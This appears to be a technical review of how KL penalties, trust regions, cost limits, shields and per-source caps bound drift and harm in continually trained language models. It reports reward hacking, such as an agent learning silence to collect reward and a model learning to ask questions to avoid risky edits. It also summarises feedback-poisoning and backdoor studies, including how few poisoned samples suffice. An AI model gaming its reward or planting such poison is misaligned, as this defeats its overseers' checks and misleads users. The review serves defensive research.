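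With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a silent teacher usually got a silent student. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since Mixtral gives silence a high probability once the teacher has been silent several times. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent could stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the agents' conversations with the original model's and chose the original 89% of the time over the 20-nat agent and 85% over the 10-nat agent.

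A budget of 10 nats is large, since it allows a one-in-a-million event to happen about 76% of the time. But it looks small when spread over 256 tokens, at less than 0.04 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. They conclude that developers should think about the total divergence, not the divergence per token. They also doubt that a teacher kept silent like this in even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged by more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, because ln 22,000 is about 10.

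Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make matters worse. A limit on total variation distance restricts how much probability may move in total, and moving 1% to an action counts the same whether the reference takes that action often or never. An agent will therefore move as much probability as the limit allows to whatever brings the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. KL divergence at least becomes infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action the reference never takes.

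Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, called a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three predictors give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as the set includes a predictor that correctly describes the trusted people, which the method ensures with high probability, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any model whose KL divergence from the imitator is within a given limit is then within the same limit of the people. The imitator needs less help over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained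 models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to rely on it where a failure would be catastrophic.

A reference model can also be overconfident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to stay close to a neural network that imitated an expert. The network's predictions became far too confident in situations the expert had never demonstrated. The KL penalty included the squared difference between the robot's mean action and the network's, divided by twice the variance of the network's prediction. For a difference of 1, a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.5, while a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 5,000. Such large penalties made learning slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem by using a reference whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations. Cohen and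 colleagues consider this kind of open-mindedness dangerous. Having the model stop and ask for help avoids the conflict, because the model then doesn't have to copy a bad guess or take a risk of its own.

### When the reward has extreme errors

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a faulty reward. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the sum of a reply's true value and an error, and find that whether the penalty succeeds depends on how often extreme errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error exceeding *t* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*.

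If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small. Suppose the reference model's probability of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. If the new model produces replies with rewards above 1,000 with probability 1%, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, and its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces replies with rewards above a million with probability 0.001%, the gain is at least as large and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the reference model's probability of exceeding *t* were e^−*t*, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

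When the extreme rewards come from errors, the new model is no more useful than the reference. Nearly all its replies are the same as before, but a tiny number of worthless ones earn enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided it has no upper bound.

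To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these reward models, although a better search might find worse sequences. Errors may also depend on true value, in which case light tails are not enough. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that training too hard against a reward model lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence is the reason.

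Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents the catastrophe, but the true value is sometimes heavy-tailed too. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, can receive the same penalty for losing a million dollars as for losing a billion.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as the order nears 1, and as the order grows it approaches a bound on the ratio of the adapted model's probabilities to the reference model's. If a harm has a rate of one in a million under the reference model, a budget of 0.1 nats lets that rate rise to 1.2% at order 1, about 0.03% at order 2 and about 0.0004% at order 10. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed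 rewards, any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite at a fixed budget.

They tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models seldom produce heavy-tailed rewards, so the researchers made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10. With KL divergence, training was unstable, and a higher training reward did not reliably mean a higher score from a stronger reward model not used in training. Higher-order divergences made both problems milder.

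### KL terms in recent training recipes

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a base model. Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 use this penalty less consistently. The ones I describe here come mostly from small research projects, so they are weak evidence about what the largest developers do.

The penalty remains common where a learned model supplies the reward, because such rewards are easy to exploit. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) uses it to train models for less widely spoken languages, and computes it from the full distribution over next tokens instead of only the sampled token. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on AI-assisted peer review, sets β to 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *PAIR* (2026), which trains agents with a reward computed from a model's internal states, sets it to 0.01.

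Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers often drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory to also hold a reference model. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) also trained without a penalty or a reference model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used no penalty for fixing bugs or for a number puzzle solved in code, but set β to 0.001 for writing stories because Llama models were unstable without it. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared training with and without the penalty and found a negligible difference in the final scores, but kept the penalty for stability in larger runs. These benchmark scores would not show whether a rare harm had become more or less frequent.

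These coefficients are too small to give a useful ratio bound. If rewards range from 0 to 1, even with β = 0.1 the optimal policy can make a reply 22,000 times more likely than the reference model does. Some recipes weaken the penalty further by averaging it over tokens, as *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) does when training a materials science model. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, this divides the penalty per nat by 1,000.

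The way a program computes the penalty can also make it ineffective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still produce wrong gradients, which can destabilize training or cause it to collapse. For instance, a program might sample replies from the current model and take the gradient of their log ratios directly. Those gradients average to zero, so the program would report the divergence correctly without reducing it.

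Even a correct KL penalty may not keep long training runs stable. Huang, Xu and Li (2026, *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*) trained models from two families on problems with checkable answers, using five recipes, one with a KL term. Accuracy rose at first and later dropped abruptly under every recipe. They attribute the drop to the model concentrating on a single strategy, a group of solutions that training reinforces together. They prove that a penalty with a fixed weight β cannot prevent this concentration if one strategy's reward is far enough above the others' relative to β. For example, if the reference model uses two strategies equally often, one has a reward 0.1 higher, and β is 0.01, the optimal model uses the better one more than 99.99% of the time.

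If an online learner's ratio bounds are measured from the previous checkpoint, they add up over successive updates, as changes to the weights do. With a bound of 0.1 nats per update and an update every five hours, a harm could become about 29 times more likely in a week. Anchoring to the original tested model means the harm can become at most 10.5% more likely than in that model, but everything the system learns has to fit within the same fixed bound.

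## Trust regions and cost limits in reinforcement learning

A policy that changes too much in one step of reinforcement learning can suddenly get much worse, so researchers have long limited the size of each update. A trust region restricts each update to policies close to the current one. A cost limit caps the average harm a policy does, by some chosen measure. Both seem to suit a product like Composer, which learns by reinforcement from its users, although the proofs behind them are informative only for tiny updates, and a trust region is usually re-centered on the model after each update.

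### The trust-region guarantee

A policy's return is the total reward it collects in one run, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ for each step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The advantage of an action is how much more return it brings than the policy's average choice in the same situation.

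The training program has data only from the old policy, and a new policy may lead to different situations. For example, a coding agent could save time by skipping tests. Most of the code worked in the situations that arose under the old policy, so skipping a test seems to do little harm. But an agent that regularly skips tests will often build on broken code, and the program has hardly any data about that.

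Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the resulting error. They estimate the new policy's return from its own action probabilities, but assume that it meets the same situations as the old one. The true return then satisfies

return(new) ≥ estimate(new) − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] × largest KL(old ‖ new)

where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and the last factor is the largest KL divergence in any situation. If the program picks the policy that makes the right-hand side as large as possible, the return cannot fall. Keeping the old policy would make the penalty zero and the right-hand side equal to the old return, so the best choice is at least that good.

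With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the number in brackets is 39,600, so an update with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats has a penalty of 396 points. The return lies between 0 and 100, and the estimate cannot exceed 200, so the theorem guarantees only that the return is above some negative number, which is true of every policy. For the penalty to be no more than 1 point, the KL divergence must be at most 0.000025 nats.

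Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, so their practical method, TRPO, caps the KL divergence instead. It caps the average divergence over the situations visited, because checking every possible situation is impractical. TRPO tended to improve steadily on simulated robots and Atari games, but the theorem doesn't cover updates as large as TRPO's.

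Even a useful version of the guarantee would concern only reward, so it would not cover harms that the reward leaves out.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish between the two directions of KL divergence, which allow very different amounts of rare harm. TRPO averages under the old policy, whereas the penalty toward a reference model usually averages under the new one. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds either way, because both directions limit total variation distance. But with a limit of 0.1 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to about 9.5% if the average is taken under the old policy, compared with 1.2% if it is taken under the new one.

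### What PPO's clipping leaves open

TRPO is hard to run on large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a simpler rule, and the resulting method, PPO, became the standard one for language models. For each sampled action, let *r* be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let *A* be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

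the smaller of *r* × *A* and clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*

where clip replaces any *r* below 0.8 with 0.8 and any *r* above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action has an advantage of 1 and an old probability of 0.4, raising its probability to 0.48 raises its term from 1 to 1.2. Beyond 0.48 the term stays at 1.2, so this example stops pushing the probability up. If the advantage is −1 and *r* has reached 1.5, the term is −1.5, and the example still pushes the probability back down.

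Clipping greatly improved PPO's performance on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best-performing KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

However, clipping only stops an example from pushing the policy further itself. Other examples can still do so, because they all change the same weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that an update can push a ratio that is already outside the clipping range even further out. They found the conditions for this in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all their tasks, although the limit was 1.2.

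Even when the ratio stays inside the range, the policy may have changed a lot, because the ratio covers only the action that was sampled. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the program sampled the first action, the ratio is 1. But the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one is infinite, because the third action has become impossible. Wang and colleagues' version of PPO measures the KL divergence in each situation and pushes the policy back when the divergence is too large. It learned faster and performed better on their benchmarks.

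Probability ratios are an even poorer measure of real change in language models, because these models choose among many thousands of tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808 and PPO doesn't clip it, although 19% of the probability has moved. Their method, DPPO, decides which updates to block by estimating the divergence between the old and new distributions. On competition mathematics, it trained a 30-billion-parameter model more stably than ratio clipping did, and to a higher score.

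For a developer worried about harm, the second example is bad under either measure. If the common token begins a refusal, the chance of anything else has risen from 1% to 20% without triggering the clip. The first example is less clear. Qi and colleagues regard the hundredfold rise as nearly harmless and want to allow it, since rare tokens help a model explore. But a rare token can also begin a harmful reply, and a limit on total variation distance barely restricts such a rise.

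### Why long responses make the bounds useless

Language model training usually doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1), which makes TRPO's penalty involve division by zero. Qi and colleagues therefore derive a version for responses of *T* tokens, in which the penalty grows roughly with the square of *T*.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show where the square comes from. Let ε now be the largest total variation distance between the two models' distributions over any next token. By token *t*, the two models' distributions over the text written so far can differ by up to (*t* − 1)ε. The error at that token is at most 4ε times this difference, and adding the errors over all tokens gives

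error ≤ 2*T*(*T* − 1)ε² ≤ *T*(*T* − 1)δ

where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). For a response of 4,096 tokens with δ = 0.0001, the error bound is 1,677, while the reward is at most 1.

Li and colleagues tighten the bound to 114 by using the fact that the difference between the two distributions over past text can't exceed 1. They lower it to 35 by adding up KL divergences before converting to total variation distance, which makes that difference grow more slowly. If the divergence over the whole response is only 0.01 nats, the bound falls to 8.2, and separate measurements of total variation distance can bring it to 4.1. They describe their guarantee as the first non-vacuous one for long responses, but at these settings it still allows an error four times the largest possible reward.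 Under the bound that gave 35, keeping the error below 0.1 requires a divergence of at most about 0.0000003 nats at every token.

All these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. A developer cannot infer that from the average, which can stay small even if the model changes a lot after a rare opening or on rare requests. Li and colleagues' method excludes a whole response from training if the divergence at any of its tokens is too large. This stabilized training on mathematics problems, but the full guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, including those that never came up in training. The method also excludes long responses more often, because they have more tokens that might exceed the limit.

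*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits at the start of a response and relaxes them toward the end, because a change in an early token affects everything after it. The method also keeps a running total of the divergence, so that many small changes, each within the limit, cannot add up to a large one.

### Limiting cost as well as change

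A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to new situations, and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and a limit *d* on each. The goal becomes

maximize average return, subject to average total cost ≤ *d*

For example, a coding agent could incur a cost of 1 each time it deletes a file without permission. A limit on such costs has the form of a behavior bound.

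The usual way to train under such a limit is to maximize reward − λ × (cost − *d*), where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The program adjusts λ as it learns:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + α × (measured cost − *d*)

If the limit is 0.05, the measured cost is 0.08 and the step size α is 10, the penalty weight λ rises by 0.3 and the next update penalizes cost more heavily. When the cost falls below the limit, λ falls. Because λ rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, the method doesn't prevent the initial violation. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but people use every intermediate policy of an online learner.

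Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, observed this delay in simulated robots. A four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. Lagrangian training roughly met the limit until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and costs spiked because λ could not rise fast enough. Fixing λ in advance didn't work well either. With λ set to 1, costs were enormous, and with λ set to 5, the robot never learned to earn any reward.

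"Constrained Policy Optimization" proposes a method, CPO, that recalculates the multiplier at each update. CPO searches a trust region around the current policy for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. Suppose a model has two weights, the reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 1), the cost rises fastest in the direction (0, 1), and the cost is already at its limit. If the step may have length at most 1, CPO moves by (1, 0), which gains some reward without raising the estimated cost. If the policy has exceeded the limit by so much that no allowed step would bring it back, CPO moves by (0, −1) and ignores reward until the cost has fallen.

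Because the estimates again assume that the new policy meets the old situations, the true cost can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that

average total cost(new) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the cap on average KL divergence and ε now measures how much the new policy's choices can change the expected cost from any one situation. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the excess could be about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total cannot exceed 100 anyway. The excess shrinks only with the square root of δ, so guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a cap of about 5 billionths of a nat.

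The measured results were much better than the bound. In the simpler tasks, CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe area, which removed nearly all the remaining excess. The networks had only two small hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and each task had only one clearly defined cost.

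### Safe RLHF and its successors

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, brought cost limits to language models. It trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harmfulness. It uses PPO and a Lagrange multiplier to make the language model as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a threshold. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from a fixed reference model.

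*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers limit the average harm score because it is hard, with neural networks, to keep the score of every possible response at or below zero. Under an average limit, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores +50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero.

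The cost model can also be wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a user wanted to get sensitive information from government databases, and the cost model rated a reply unsafe even though it refused and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The researchers attribute part of the problem to training on comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless replies, the training data still mark one as more harmful, and enough such comparisons can push that reply's score into the unsafe range.

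Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on plain labels of safe and unsafe, and its judgments agree with people's about 92% of the time. They also replace the changing multiplier with a penalty with a fixed weight, which applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty weight is 100, the policy that maximizes this objective exceeds the limit by at most 0.01, because a larger excess would incur a penalty greater than any possible gain in reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

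The theorem covers only the exact optimum and limits only the average score from the cost model, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "certifiable" suggests. Pandit and colleagues state that they do not enforce safety on each response. If the cost model disagrees with people on 8% of cases, a small average score is weak evidence about a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

Researchers still use the Safe RLHF objective. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on it, though with a model of only 70 million parameters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed, generates several replies and picks the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness. Setting λ below a calibrated value pushed the average cost over the limit, and setting it higher made the replies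 less helpful than necessary. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies Lagrangian training to robot models inside a learned simulator, where violations early in training do not hurt anyone.

### Staying safe while the task changes

An online learner has to keep its costs down as its tasks change, and remember how to do so when old tasks return. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) presents three tests of this. In the first, a simulated two-legged runner must stay below about 3.2 meters per second. The program removes or restores its front or back leg every million steps, for eight phases in all. The second test makes similar changes to a many-legged robot. In the third, a robot arm learns a series of household tasks and must not tip over a coffee mug.

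Existing methods generally could not both respect the limits and avoid forgetting. An earlier study from the same research program, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), compared CPO with PPO plus elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights. The consolidated policy forgot less than CPO but violated the speed limit heavily. This makes sense because consolidation preserves whatever the policy learned before, including unsafe behavior that earned reward. Subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward produced a policy that forgot less than CPO and was about as safe. In their larger study, Coursey and colleagues found that such combinations only partly resolve the conflict.

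The tests were also easier than deployment in two ways. The learner received a signal when the task changed, whereas a deployed language model gets no signal when its users start asking for something new. And the limits were soft, so the robot could sometimes break them as long as it met them on average.

### Rare, severe failures

Frequent small harms and a rare, enormous harm can have the same average cost, so a limit on average cost doesn't distinguish between them. For example, one agent might leave a stray file, at a cost of 1, in 1% of its tasks, while another destroys a customer's database, at a cost of 10,000, in one task in a million. Both have an average cost of 0.01 per task. A developer could run the second agent for hundreds of thousands of tasks and measure an average cost of zero.

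A chance constraint directly limits the probability of a bad outcome. It might allow the cost to exceed 100 in at most one task in ten million, which would rule out the second agent. But it doesn't account for how far the cost exceeds 100, so losing one database and losing every database would count the same.

A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst cases, and its effect depends on how many cases it includes. In the worst 1% of tasks, both agents have an average cost of 1, because the database failures are averaged with many harmless tasks. In the worst one in a million, the averages are 1 and 10,000. The constraint therefore has to be restricted to cases as rare as the failure itself, and measuring those takes millions of tests. Achiam and colleagues cite work by Yinlam Chow and colleagues (2015) on training policies under percentile limits of this kind.

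A run-time shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that break a rule, without needing to estimate these probabilities. Achiam and colleagues describe a design for self-driving cars by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016), in which a neural network learns what the car should try to do, but a planner that doesn't learn chooses the final path and enforces the safety constraints. Coursey and colleagues also list two methods from control engineering. Reachability analysis identifies situations that could lead to harm whatever the agent does next, so a controller can avoid them. A control barrier function limits how fast the agent may approach danger. If a robot is 10 meters from a wall and each step may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance, it will be at least 8 meters away after one step and 6.4 after two, and it will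 never reach the wall.

A shield keeps working when the model's weights change, because updates don't change the shield. A coding agent's shield could refuse every deletion outside the project folder, regardless of how the agent had been trained. But a shield needs a rule that a program can check and a reliable model of what each action will do. Both are available for keeping a robot away from a wall or enforcing file permissions, but not for preventing bad medical advice.

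### How small steps add up

Even a trust region small enough to give a meaningful guarantee for one update may offer little protection over many. Suppose each update changes the distribution of replies to a certain request by at most 0.0002 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between successive versions is at most √(0.0002/2) = 0.01. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so after *n* updates

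distance from the first version ≤ 0.01 × *n*

After 100 updates the bound is 1, the largest possible distance, so it no longer excludes anything. At one update every five hours, this takes three weeks.

The true worst case is only slightly slower. If every update uses its whole budget to make one harmful reply more likely, the reply's probability can rise from one in a million to 50% in about 80 updates, or less than 17 days, and approach 100% after about 157 updates. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the distance moved, so ten updates in the same direction produce about 100 times the divergence of one.

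Updates in unrelated directions partly cancel, so the model's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates. A hundred such updates would move the model about as far as 10 in a straight line. But a persistent flaw in the reward, such as the one that taught Composer to avoid risky edits by asking questions, pushes every update in the same direction.

PPO's clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move, because each round of training measures change from the policy the previous round produced. Safe RLHF and Pandit and colleagues' method add a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model. This penalty applies throughout training, although a large enough reward can outweigh it.

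As with ratio bounds, a hard limit measured from the tested model would stop the accumulation. If a developer allows a total variation distance of at most 0.1 from that model, no reply or group of replies can become more than 10 percentage points more common. In the worst case, updates of 0.01 would reach this limit after ten cycles, or about two days. Measuring the actual distance from the tested model usually makes more sense than adding up the worst cases, since updates that cancel each other out leave room for more. Once the model reaches the limit, the developer has to stop the learning, undo some of it, or test the current model thoroughly enough to make it the new reference.

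CPO compares the policy's expected cost with the same limit *d* at every update, so an excess at one update doesn't raise the limit for the next. This protects only against harms that the cost includes, and only while the program keeps measuring the cost on fresh data.

### STABLE

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) limits how much each update can change a language model that learns new facts one after another. For each new passage, the system trains a LoRA adapter and tests how merging it would change the model. If the change is within the limit, the system merges the adapter. If not, it multiplies the adapter's weights by a factor between 0.1 and 1, using up to five trials to find the largest factor that keeps the change within the limit. If even a factor of 0.1 exceeds the limit, the system rejects the adapter.

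Hoy and Celik compared three measures of change. The first is the drop in accuracy on questions about earlier passages. The second is the loss of confidence, measured as the increase in bits per token when each model scores its own answers. The third is KL divergence, also in bits per token (one bit is about 0.69 nats). They ran each version 12 times on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight passages per run, and averaged accuracy over questions on all eight passages.

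| Measure | Budget per merge | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy after eight edits | Final KL divergence from original, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | 10 points | 34% | 38% | 1.46 |
| Accuracy drop | 7 points | 33% | 38% | 1.39 |
| Confidence | 0.08 bits | 32% | 35% | 1.35 |
| Confidence | 0.06 bits | 33% | 35% | 1.84 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits | 33% | 34% | 1.56 |
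| KL divergence | 0.5 bits | 32% | 29% | 1.46 |

With a KL budget of 0.7 bits per merge, the model ended up 1.56 bits from the original, more than twice the budget. The average divergence between one version and the next was only 0.25 to 0.45 bits, so each step looked acceptable. Those steps add up to about 2.5 bits, more than the final distance, which suggests that the edits moved the model in different directions, as one would expect from passages on unrelated subjects. Feedback with a consistent bias could move a model much further under the same budget.

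The stricter KL budget of 0.5 bits only slightly reduced the model's final distance from the original, and accuracy fell below its starting level. Limiting the drop in accuracy gave better results at a similar distance. Hoy and Celik conclude that the choice of measure matters even when the total drift is about the same. However, the differences are modest given the small number of runs, and they report no comparison with a model that merged every adapter in full, so it is impossible to tell how much forgetting the budgets prevented.

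These budgets are also far too loose to control rare harm. At 0.7 bits per token, a 20-token answer could diverge by about 10 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million reply more likely than not. Hoy and Celik dropped extreme values from their KL averages. They explain that most of these values came from single tokens that had almost no probability under the original model and much more under the adapted one. Dropping them makes the averages steadier, but a developer looking for new harmful behavior would want to examine those tokens first.

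## Limiting the influence of any one source of feedback

A limit on the size of an update doesn't control whose feedback determines its direction. When a deployed model learns from users' votes and corrections, some users may try to change it for everyone else, which is called feedback poisoning. A developer can guard against this by limiting how much each source contributes to an update. These limits are simple to apply to one account in one update, but they are less effective against an attacker who uses a hundred accounts or spreads the attack over a year. They also reduce the influence of honest people whose feedback is unusual.

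### One user's votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much an ordinary user could influence a model. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the model's replies, but could not write the replies or edit the training data. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of the attacker's votes and ordinary preference data. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

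Afterwards, when the model had to choose between two answers, it often chose the attacker's falsehood. On questions about an invented animal, the share of false choices rose from 5% to 51% with one version of the attack and to 65% with another. For fake financial news, it rose from 34% to about 81%. A model that guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so at 51% the model had stopped favoring the truth but had not clearly adopted the falsehood. Scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the attack.

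The attack had less effect on free text. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them from the attacker, the model did not repeat the false claims about the animal or the markets. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, with 60% of the model's programs skipping a check that confirms a website's identity after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model toward something it can already do than to override its knowledge. If so, refusals may be vulnerable too, since a safety-trained model can usually already comply.

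One person would rarely supply 10% of a popular product's feedback, but 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1%, still led the model to choose the fake financial news 73% of the time. The results depend on the training method. With DPO, a common method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies, Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for free text, although they call the effects comparable. They did not test commercial systems, which may filter feedback before training on it.

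### Why a percentage can be the wrong cap

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to implant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Here the intended behavior was producing gibberish.

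Training on 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. A hundred documents were not enough for any model. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what an online learner does. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

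If a developer limits each source to 0.1% of the training data, a source can supply 10 examples to a dataset of 10,000 and 1,000 to a dataset of a million. If 250 poisoned examples are enough for an attack at either size, the cap stops the attack only while the dataset has fewer than 250,000 examples. A fixed limit on the number of examples would be safer, but it would have to apply over the system's whole life, because a source that supplied one example in each five-hour cycle would reach 250 in about 52 days. Spreading the examples out may even help an attacker. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data.

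Some theory seems to contradict these findings. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied how many false comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to impose a chosen policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, summarize the answer as a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. They themselves study an attacker who reverses existing votes. In their simplified model of DPO, each reversal changes the total gradient by at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. If the gradient at the attacker's target has length *G*, then

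number of reversed votes ≥ *G* / 2β

With *G* = 20 and β = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 reversals.

The theory and the experiments are compatible if the attackers have different goals. When honest votes contradict the attacker's target, adding more of them increases *G*, so the attack becomes harder as the dataset grows. But honest users almost never type a backdoor's trigger, so even a large number of their votes hardly counteracts the backdoor. The same may be true of attacks on a subject that few people ask about. A cap on each source's share is therefore suited to defending against attempts to change the model broadly, while a cap on the number of examples from each source is suited to defending against narrow attacks.

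### Clipping each source's gradient

Clipping limits the strength of a contribution as well as the number of examples. The developer first averages all the examples from one source into a single gradient, so that 200 votes from one account count once. The developer then shrinks any gradient longer than *C* to length *C*, and averages over the *n* sources. If the step size is η, replacing one source's gradient *g* with any other gradient *g*′ changes the update by

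η × |*g* − *g*′| / *n* ≤ 2η*C* / *n*

because two vectors of length at most *C* can be at most 2*C* apart. With η = 0.01, *C* = 1 and 1,000 sources, the update moves by at most 0.00002. If the 1,800 honest examples in Hillel and colleagues' main experiments had each come from a different user, equal weighting would have cut the attacker's weight from 10% to about 0.06%.

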